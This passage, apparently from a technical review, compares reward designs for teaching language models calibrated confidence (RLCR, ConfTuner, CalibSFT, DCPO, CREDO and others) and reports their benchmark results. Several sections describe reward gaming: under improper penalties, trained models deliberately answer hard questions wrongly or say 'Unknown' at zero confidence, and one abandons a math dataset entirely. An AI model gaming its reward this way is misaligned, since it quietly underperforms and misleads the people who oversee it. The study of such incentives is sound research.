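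Two earlier methods rewarded calibration alone. *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) first fine-tunes the model on measured success rates, then applies a reward based on the Brier score. *Rewarding Doubt*, the logarithmic-score method that did well on TriviaQA, clips the score to keep the penalty finite. (Other papers often cite its first version, which lists Stangel as the lead author.) Damani and colleagues say *Rewarding Doubt* showed that a model can keep its accuracy if the reward changes only the text after the answer. This may be why the method didn't lower accuracy on TriviaQA.

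Damani and colleagues tried the same restriction with the Brier reward. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The Brier score was 0.24, about what the model would have got by stating 0.62 for every answer, so the model seems to have learned little more than its average success rate.

### Paying for accuracy and honesty together

The main method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It adds the usual reward for a right answer to the Brier penalty:

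reward = outcome − (c − outcome)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². For an answer with probability p of being right, the Brier penalty averages (c − p)² + p(1 − p), as before, so the average reward is

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is therefore highest when the model states c = p. That reward is p², which rises with p, so the model should also pick the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 still earns 0, but an honest attempt now earns at least that much on average.

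Under RLCR, the same increase in p adds more to the average reward when p is already high. Raising p from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 0.18, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 adds only 0.02. With an ordinary correct-or-incorrect reward, both improvements add 0.10.

The RLCR reward is also an average of the rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues over many thresholds. Suppose the threshold t is drawn at random with density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more common, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above t. A right answer then earns

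∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

and a wrong one costs

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = c²

These are exactly the amounts in RLCR. A single threshold only tests whether p is above or below one value, but averaging over all thresholds makes any error in c lower the expected reward.

### Why a larger penalty breaks the reward

It might seem safer to punish miscalibration more heavily. If the Brier penalty is doubled, an honest answer earns

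p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model does better to answer those questions wrongly on purpose. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one gives

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is negative when p is below about 0.65. The table gives the average reward for an honest answer. In every column, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

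| Chance of being right | Brier penalty only | RLCR | Bonus with doubled Brier penalty | Bonus with logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |

Tan and colleagues give general conditions for a reward that a model can't game in this way. One, which PPO-C fails, limits how fast the rewards for right and wrong answers can change as confidence rises, so that honest confidence is the best choice for any given answer. Another is that, as confidence approaches 0, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

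That last condition is easy to check. At a confidence of 0, right and wrong answers both earn 0 under RLCR, while under the doubled penalty a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Under the logarithmic penalty, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches 0. Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted average of Kalai and colleagues' rule over thresholds, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

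The size of the penalty matters only relative to the bonus for a right answer. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus works with any bounded scoring rule. For example, a bonus of 2 would fix the doubled Brier penalty, because the whole reward would then be twice RLCR's. No finite bonus fully fixes the logarithmic penalty, but a developer can reduce the problem by scaling the penalty down. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19, which leaves an incentive to cheat only when p is below about 1.3%.

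### Do models discover the loophole?

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and on the original and a modified version of HotpotQA. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and supplies those paragraphs along with irrelevant ones. The modified version removes two paragraphs at random, so some questions lack the information needed to answer them. The table shows accuracy after training.

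| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Bonus with doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Bonus with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Bonus with reduced logarithmic penalty | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 31.4% |

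Compared with the correct-or-incorrect reward, the doubled penalty cut accuracy on the modified HotpotQA by 16% for easy questions and 54% for hard ones. A model that gives up on questions it is likely to get wrong would show this pattern, and by the end of training this one sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The theory doesn't predict when a model will abandon hard questions. Under the doubled penalty, the model abandoned DeepMath completely but kept attempting hard BigMath problems, although it solved only about a third of them. Tan and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. They also warn that selective gaming is easy to miss, because total accuracy can rise during training even as the model abandons the hardest questions.

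Damani and colleagues got mixed results with the logarithmic penalty too. In their first test, a guessing game, the model saw up to five random draws from five options and predicted the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic penalty, the model almost always gave the invalid answer, and its accuracy was 0. With RLCR, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02.

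On HotpotQA, the same logarithmic reward caused no collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But this test may have missed some gaming of the reward, because many of the training questions lacked a relevant paragraph, while the test questions included every relevant paragraph. A model that had learned to give up when information was missing would probably have rarely done so on the test.

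### RLCR on HotpotQA

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. One third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, one third with one and one third with neither. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence from 0 to 1. They used GRPO with 32 responses per question and omitted the usual division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

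The RLVR comparison model was trained the same way, but with the correct-or-incorrect reward. It was not trained to state a confidence, so the researchers asked for one after it answered. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. This classifier is a strong baseline because it has as many parameters as the model it rates, but it roughly doubles the size of the system.

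The right half of the table averages six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and everyday knowledge.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other tasks: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, average token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
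| RLVR with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's accuracy and ECE add up to 100% on HotpotQA and almost 100% on the other tasks, so it must have claimed to be nearly certain almost every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, which means its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, this near certainty looked well calibrated.

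RLCR lowered the model's confidence and also made its confidence scores better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC rose to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tasks, whereas PPO-M and PPO-C left it close to chance. The model also used the whole confidence scale. These results are better evidence of the improved separation than the fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03.

Still, the gain on HotpotQA is modest by Brier score. RLCR scored 0.21, while stating 0.62 for every answer would score about 0.24. On the other tasks, RLCR also scored 0.21, and the separate classifier scored 0.27, worse than the 0.25 from always stating 0.5.

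Average token probability had a high ECE on HotpotQA, but it ranked answers slightly better than RLCR did. Temperature or Platt scaling might have corrected much of that calibration error, but the baselines include neither. Rescaling would have been less useful on the other tasks, where token probability had an AUROC of only 0.60.

Damani and colleagues also trained a model with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is a rescaled version of Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. When the model was then instructed not to abstain and to state its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31 and its AUROC was 0.61. Training with a single threshold therefore taught the model something about its chance of success, but much less than RLCR did.

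The benefit varied between two further models. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 after RLVR and 0.09 after RLCR. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.36 and 0.23, so most of the error remained even on the task used for training. The difference for Qwen3-8B was about the same on other tasks, where ECE was 0.29 after RLVR and 0.17 after RLCR. Accuracy was similar under both rewards.

### RLCR on mathematics

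The researchers repeated the experiment with 15,000 BigMath problems that have numerical answers, which an automatic checker can mark almost perfectly. They also tested a version with a warm-up, in which the model learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's analyses of 500 solutions before RLCR began. These analyses contained no confidence scores.

| Method | Mathematics accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other tasks: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
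|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| RLVR with separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| RLCR with warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

Here the classifier matched RLCR's calibration and was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR matched it at this only with the warm-up, which lowered accuracy on other tasks by about 7 points. The researchers read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to do this raised accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%, though ECE also rose from 0.18 to 0.21. The warm-up had therefore damaged the format of the answers more than the model's knowledge.

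### The reward or the written analysis?

RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty. Either change could explain the better calibration. To separate their effects, Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model to skip the analysis and gave the RLVR model the full analysis prompt.

| Model | Tokens per HotpotQA answer | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on other tasks |
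|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR without analysis | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLVR with analysis | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLVR | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the RLVR model to reflect on its uncertainty lowered ECE by only 0.03 on HotpotQA. Without the analysis, the RLCR model used about as many tokens as the RLVR model and was still far better calibrated. However, it had written analyses throughout training, so this comparison doesn't show how well calibrated a model would be if it had never written any.

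The researchers also tested whether the analyses contain useful information. They trained classifiers to predict whether answers were right, using either the RLVR model's text or the RLCR model's text with the confidence removed. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted better with the RLCR text. It made little difference to a classifier with 7 billion, apparently because the larger classifier could find the same signs of error in the solution itself.

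### Using the stated confidence to choose answers

Damani and colleagues sampled several answers from the RLCR model and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. Averaged over seven datasets, this was more accurate than a plain majority vote and than picking the single most confident answer. It also beat votes weighted by the likelihood of the text.

They attribute the gain to better calibration, but calibration alone can't explain it, because weighted voting needs scores that separate right and wrong answers to the same question. Some evidence suggests that RLCR's confidence responds to the particular solution. The stated confidence varied more across 16 different solutions to one question than across 16 separate analyses of one solution.

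Analyzing the same answer repeatedly and averaging the confidences also lowered the Brier score, but only modestly, because the confidences were usually close together.

The model's confidences are not always consistent with each other. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences in all the different answers should add up to at most 1. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 1. On other datasets they were often higher, so the model could still be confident in two contradictory answers. Even there, the totals were closer to 1 than the RLVR model's.

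### Rewards that lean one way

A model in training rarely states the true probability exactly, so it matters how much the expected reward falls when the stated confidence is too high or too low. Under RLCR, a confidence 0.2 too high lowers the expected reward as much as one 0.2 too low. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that are still highest on average for accurate confidence but fall more for errors in one direction than in the other.

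One of them gives c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. It is the equally weighted average of Kalai and colleagues' rule over all thresholds, and Tan and colleagues call it the Brier-log hybrid. Overconfidence-4, at the other end of their range, penalizes high confidence less. The table shows how much average reward a model loses by misstating a true probability of 0.6.

| Reward | Loss from stating 0.8 | Loss from stating 0.4 |
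|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with rewards from across this range and compared mean confidence with accuracy. The correct-or-incorrect reward produced the most overconfidence, and the models became less overconfident as the rewards leaned further towards underconfidence. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. A developer who expects confident errors to be harmful could therefore choose a reward that leans towards underconfidence.

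That choice can reduce accuracy even when the reward can't be gamed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with the Brier-log hybrid reached 33.1% accuracy on easy DeepMath problems, compared with 51.1% for RLCR and 53.1% for the correct-or-incorrect reward. This may be because the hybrid gives so little reward for uncertain answers. When a model accurately reports a 30% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.05 under the hybrid, 0.09 under RLCR and 0.30 under the correct-or-incorrect reward. On the other three datasets, the hybrid's accuracy was close to that of the other rewards.

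### Supervised training with a Brier loss

Reinforcement learning isn't necessary if the only goal is to improve the stated confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tune a model directly on whether its answers were right. The model answers a question, and the method reads the probability q_i that it gives to each possible confidence i from 0 to 100. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

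Σ_i q_i × (y − i/100)²

The loss is the average Brier score over the confidences the model might state. Suppose the model is equally likely to state 90% or 50%, and the answer is wrong. The loss is then 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53, and training makes the model more likely to state the lower confidence.

As with the ordinary Brier score, the average loss is lowest for an honest report, which here means putting all the probability on the number closest to p. If p is 0.667, that number is 67. Right-or-wrong labels are enough, so nobody has to supply 67 as a target.

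The loss applies to the confidence after the model has written its answer, so it doesn't directly reward wrong answers as the pure Brier reward does. It doesn't reward right answers either, so unlike RLCR, it doesn't train the model to be more accurate.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others. They also trained the same models with SaySelf. The table gives ECE and AUROC, in that order, averaged over the five datasets.

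| Model | Original | SaySelf | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.277 / 0.59 | 0.249 / 0.59 | 0.108 / 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.378 / 0.62 | 0.341 / 0.62 | 0.287 / 0.69 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.439 / 0.52 | 0.406 / 0.57 | 0.188 / 0.68 |

ConfTuner improved both calibration and discrimination for all three models, but the reduction in ECE varied widely. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen. The Qwen result is much worse than the 0.03 RLCR achieved with a related model, but the two papers used different prompts and test conditions, so the figures don't show which method is better.

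ConfTuner also takes little data and computation to train. It needed 2,000 questions with one answer each and four minutes of training on four graphics processors. SaySelf took two hours and used 100 sampled answers per question to estimate success rates.

The same training can produce a verifier for another model's answers. Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate answers from GPT-4o, whose weights they couldn't change. Averaged over the five datasets, GPT-4o's own stated confidence had an ECE of 0.164 and an AUROC of 0.59. Llama's ratings had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.63, so they were clearly better calibrated but only slightly better at identifying GPT-4o's mistakes.

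## Where do confidence rewards fall short, and what has been tried?

RLCR adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a correct answer, so a model gets the most reward on average when its confidence is accurate. Training doesn't always produce accurate confidence, however. The model may almost never sample the right confidence value, its answers may become less accurate during training, or its answer may already be determined before it writes the token that supplies the confidence. Researchers have proposed a fix for each problem and tested most of the fixes on the same open model, Qwen3-8B.

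### Models start with a few high values

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that the model states. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses, and they repeated a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

The mathematics of the update explains why this habit persists. Suppose the model chooses from a fixed list of confidence values. If it states value i with probability π_i, value i earns an average reward of u_i, and the average over all values is J, then the gradient for the logit of value i is

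π_i × (u_i − J)

A confidence value that the model rarely states therefore gets a small update, even if it is the right one. For example, an answer might have a 30% chance of being right, while the model states 0.95 with probability 0.98 and 0.30 with probability 0.02. The gradient toward 0.30 is then 0.008. If the model stated the two values equally often, the gradient would be 0.106, about 13 times as large. In practice the model learns from samples, and when it states 0.30 with probability 0.02, a group of eight responses includes that value only 15% of the time.

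When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise, and the model still gave few different confidence values per question. It had shifted probability among the values it usually gave, which corrects the average confidence but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

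### Supervised preparation

Their repair, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response then gets a new confidence, halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. Across all 50 responses the average is still 0.6, so a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should learn to state 0.6.

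This blended target makes stated confidence less accurate when a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that a target of the same form pulls the optimal confidence toward the question's success rate. In the example, a model that was certain an answer was wrong would learn to state a confidence of 0.3 instead of 0.

The model solved many questions either every time or never, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. CalibSFT therefore draws an equal number of responses for each target value. It trains the model to write the new confidence after every response, but to imitate the reasoning only in correct responses.

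The table shows results for Qwen3-8B trained on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems. The familiar tasks are eight sets of mathematics problems, and the new tasks are eight sets of factual and general reasoning questions.

| Training | Familiar: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | New: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.66 | 0.469 |
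| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.61 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.182 |

On its own, CalibSFT nearly halved ECE on new tasks but made the model worse at ranking its answers there. Reinforcement learning afterwards more than reversed that decline. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other confidence rewards, and CalibSFT lowered ECE and raised AUROC for each of them on both familiar and new tasks. The smallest drop in ECE was from 0.200 to 0.185 on familiar tasks, and the largest was from 0.480 to 0.174 on new ones. For Gemma4-E2B, adding CalibSFT before RLCR lowered average ECE on six test sets from 0.234 to 0.125.

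The new tasks remain difficult. RLCR alone had a Brier score of 0.311 on them, worse than the 0.25 that stating 0.5 for every answer would score. With CalibSFT first, the score was 0.232, but those models also learned from 50 extra responses per question, so the comparison doesn't hold the amount of training constant.

### Do accuracy and calibration pull against each other?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that rewarding an overconfident model for both accuracy and calibration pushes its confidence in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, stating 0.9 confidence after right answers and 0.8 after wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.85. Training that raises its accuracy to 0.6 makes the 0.9 responses more common, so average confidence rises to 0.86, even though it should fall to correct the model's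 overconfidence.

In general, if ℓ is the calibration loss and c the average confidence, the overlap between the two gradients (their inner product, in a metric suited to probability distributions) is

−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(correctness, confidence)

The derivative is positive when the model is overconfident, and the covariance is positive when right answers tend to get higher confidence. When both are positive, the overlap is negative, so the two updates partly cancel.

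The gradient result is compatible with the theorem behind RLCR. The theorem describes the policy with the highest expected reward, which gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability, so accuracy and calibration don't conflict there. The gradient result describes a single step by a policy that is still overconfident. The two goals can require opposite steps before the policy reaches their shared optimum, and training in this experiment ended after about 120 steps, whether or not the policy had reached it.

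The derivation also treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, so it doesn't prove that raising accuracy worsens calibration. In the example, accuracy rises by 0.10 and confidence by only 0.01, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.35 to 0.26. Moving probability from wrong answers to right ones can never raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy, because the two kinds of answer can't differ in confidence by more than 1. The conflict is therefore between two updates computed separately.

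A simpler reason RLCR could slow learning on hard problems is that its reward rises less with each improvement when the chance of success is low. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation offsets some of this.) Ma and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Compared with an ordinary GRPO model that also had to state its confidence, RLCR was more accurate on the three easier test sets but less accurate on the two AIME sets, where both models solved fewer than half the problems. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so this is weak evidence.

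### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues propose DCPO, which splits each response into a solution and a stated confidence. The solution tokens get credit only for a right answer, and the confidence tokens get credit only for being close to a target. As in CalibSFT, that target blends the success rate across the group of responses with the response's own result. DCPO separates only the credit, since the same weights still produce both parts.

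DCPO measures closeness by absolute difference, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a question's success rate is 0.7 and the target gives equal weight to that rate and to whether the answer is correct. Right answers then have a target of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.35. A model that can't tell them apart minimises its average absolute error by always stating 0.85, the more common target, instead of the calibrated 0.70. The paper's proof that the method gives accurate confidence assumes a strictly proper rule.

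DCPO still did well in the paper's tests on five sets of mathematics problems, with an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation of credit, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. Removing each response's own result from the target raised ECE to 0.209, and removing the group's success rate lowered accuracy by 2 points.

Three other groups have since used both DCPO and RLCR to train Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR. Their test sets and training settings differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The ordinary model in each row was trained only for correctness, but it also had to state its confidence when tested.

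| Experiment | Ordinary RLVR: accuracy | RLCR: accuracy | RLCR: ECE | DCPO: accuracy | DCPO: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, five test sets | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.139 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, the same five | 60.2% | 53.9% | 0.105 | 58.8% | 0.139 |
| Fan and colleagues, seven test sets | 70.6% | 68.2% | 0.159 | 72.2% | 0.217 |
| Wang and colleagues, eight test sets | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.145 | 64.7% | 0.122 |

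DCPO was more accurate than RLCR in three of the four experiments, so separating the credit probably protects accuracy. DCPO isn't reliably better calibrated, since each method had the lower ECE in two experiments.

The apparent loss of accuracy from these rewards also depends on the baseline. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* reports that RLCR lost 9.9 points of accuracy and DCPO 5.0, but it compares them with an ordinary model that didn't have to state its confidence and scored 63.8%. Compared with the same model when it is asked for its confidence, they lost 6.3 and 1.4 points.

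### The last token repeats a decision already made

Some systems measure confidence by the probability of the answer token, such as "Safe" or "B", instead of a stated number. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, studied why RLVR leaves this probability too high. They sampled 64 responses per question from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to 99.8% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset. This left so few better-calibrated responses that rewarding them can't help much.

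They then replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, still with a probability near 1. The answer token therefore mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, a problem shared by judges that reason before giving a verdict.

Their fix trains the answer token directly and the rest of the response with GRPO. The token's target probability is 1 if the answer is right, and is split evenly over the options if it is wrong. Lowering the chosen option's probability any further would make another answer more likely than the one the model's reasoning supports.

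The models trained on 500 examples of either everyday-knowledge questions (CommonsenseQA) or content moderation (OpenAI Moderation). The table also includes two tasks the models did not train on, OpenBookQA (science questions) and XSTest (safe and unsafe prompts). It gives accuracy, then ECE, averaged across the three model sizes.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | OpenAI Moderation | OpenBookQA | XSTest |
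|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0%, 0.226 | 79.4%, 0.193 | 86.3%, 0.123 | 79.8%, 0.189 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.3%, 0.074 | 86.5%, 0.042 | 86.9%, 0.046 | 83.0%, 0.090 |
| GRPO | 79.8%, 0.187 | 88.5%, 0.113 | 91.1%, 0.077 | 84.6%, 0.153 |
| GRPO with token loss | 78.4%, 0.131 | 88.9%, 0.076 | 92.5%, 0.030 | 85.4%, 0.103 |

The token loss lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and dataset while keeping most of GRPO's accuracy. Plain supervised fine-tuning, in which the model answers without reasoning, was less accurate but had a lower ECE than the new method in nine of the 12.

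The targets leave some overconfidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and there are K options, the average target for the chosen option is p + (1 − p)/K. For a yes-or-no verdict with a 70% chance of being right, the average target is 0.85. The main results also don't include AUROC, so they don't show whether the token's probability became better at identifying mistakes. Yaldiz and colleagues report that recalibrating the model after training tended to improve calibration further.

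### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

Fan and colleagues argue that having the model write its confidence as text is a problem. If the right confidence is 0.7 and the model writes 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, its reports average 0.7, but its expected squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 0.7. The model can avoid this penalty by always writing the same number in the same situation, but in practice the numbers also cluster on a few values across different answers. And because the number is randomly sampled, there is no direct way to compute how a small change in the weights would change the error, so training relies on trying values and comparing rewards.

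Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, that have no other use. At the end of a response, the confidence is

c = σ(z_H − z_L)

where z_H and z_L are the tokens' logits. This is a continuous number with no sampling involved, so ordinary gradient descent can minimise its squared error against the same kind of blended target. The solution still learns from a correctness reward.

Fan and colleagues ran a test that separates the effect of sampling from the effect of training. They took models that state their confidence as text and, instead of sampling one number, averaged the numbers each model might have written, weighted by probability. This needed no retraining and raised AUROC for every model. On mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.864 for the ordinary GRPO model and from 0.848 to 0.858 for the DCPO model. ECE changed much less, so better calibration required different training.

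On mathematics, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy, an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933 in one training run. DCPO, the most accurate alternative, averaged 72.2%, 0.217 and 0.848 over three runs. Several parts of CREDO contribute to its higher accuracy. Its accuracy was 72.1%, about the same as DCPO's, without the extra weight it gives to responses whose result differs most from the model's confidence. Accuracy was lower still, at 70.9%, when the model did not write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, and 69.6% when it wrote the analysis but was not rewarded for it.

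A continuous score also gives an operator more thresholds to choose from. On mathematics, CREDO had 372 usable thresholds, DCPO had 22 and RLCR had 15. When each system answered only the 80% of questions it was most confident about, accuracy was 96.2% for CREDO, 94.1% for DCPO and 91.0% for RLCR. On code, the difference between CREDO (68.6%) and DCPO (67.9%) was within the noise.

### A companion model

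*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* proposes CoCal, a method that moves confidence estimation out of the policy. The policy trains with GRPO for correctness alone. A separate four-layer network, the companion, learns to predict from the policy's internal state whether each response is correct. It trains on the responses the policy produced during the policy's own training, in order, including the early mistakes that become rare later. Since the policy never receives a confidence reward, such a reward can't reduce its accuracy.

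With Qwen3-8B on the five sets of mathematics problems, the companion had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896. RLCR had 0.105 and 0.857, DCPO had 0.139 and 0.831, and both were also less accurate. An identical network trained only on the finished policy's responses had an ECE of 0.120 and an AUROC of 0.872, and needed 14 extra hours of sampling on one GPU. It ranked answers better than RLCR but had a higher ECE, so the companion's lead over RLCR depends largely on learning from the whole training history. Agreement among ten samples ranked answers slightly better than the companion, with an AUROC of 0.904, but took almost nine times as long per question.

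The companion's advantage was larger on five sets of factual questions, where the policy was right only 31% of the time. A version trained on plain right-or-wrong labels had an AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.666 for RLCR. Another version had an ECE of 0.104, compared with 0.176 for the same network trained afterwards, 0.354 for RLCR and 0.483 for DCPO. This second version's training targets are low by design. A right answer gets the question's success rate and a wrong one gets 0, so a question the policy solves 70% of the time has an average target of 0.49. This bias helps on a hard new task, but it made the companion underconfident on the 2023 AMC problems, where mean confidence was 0.68 and accuracy was 86%.

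The companion needs access to the policy's internal states, which commercial providers don't usually offer. It also doesn't make the confidence that the model states in its text any more reliable.

### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep the stated number but ask for a second one. The model states its confidence in its reasoning, r, as well as its confidence in its answer, c. The reward is RLCR's minus an extra penalty:

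- λ₁(c − r)² if the answer is right
- λ₂r² if the answer is wrong

The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer when the model has low confidence in the reasoning behind it. The second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

Together they also shift the best confidence downward. If both weights equal λ and an answer has probability p of being right, the reward is highest on average at

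c = p / (1 + λp(1 − p)), r = pc

With λ = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.54 for the answer and 0.32 for the reasoning. The reward is therefore no longer proper and encourages underconfidence, although an honest attempt still gets a higher reward than a deliberately wrong answer.

Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics problems from BigMath and tested them on six new tasks, three factual and three requiring more complex reasoning. The table gives accuracy, AUROC and ECE on those tasks.

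| Model | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% / 0.54 / 0.20 | 47.3% / 0.54 / 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.0% / 0.66 / 0.22 | 51.6% / 0.69 / 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 42.1% / 0.64 / 0.28 | 43.3% / 0.64 / 0.19 |

ECE fell for all three models, but AUROC rose for only one, which suggests that much of the gain came from generally lower confidence. A test that removed one penalty at a time also suggests this. For Qwen2.5-7B, penalizing only wrong answers gave an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.53, while penalizing only right answers gave 0.21 and 0.55. Accuracy rose by more than a point in both cases, so the second number may be more useful for keeping accuracy than for detecting mistakes.

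### New tasks, larger models and frontier developers

Confidence rewards lose much of their effect on tasks the model wasn't trained on. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics and measured an ECE of 0.159 on mathematics and 0.228 on code. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* reports a larger increase for the same model and method, from 0.105 on mathematics to 0.354 on factual questions. Mean confidence in that study was almost the same on both tasks (0.60 and 0.62), but accuracy fell from 54% to 31%. The model had learned how confident to be on mathematics and was about as confident on factual questions, which it usually got wrong.

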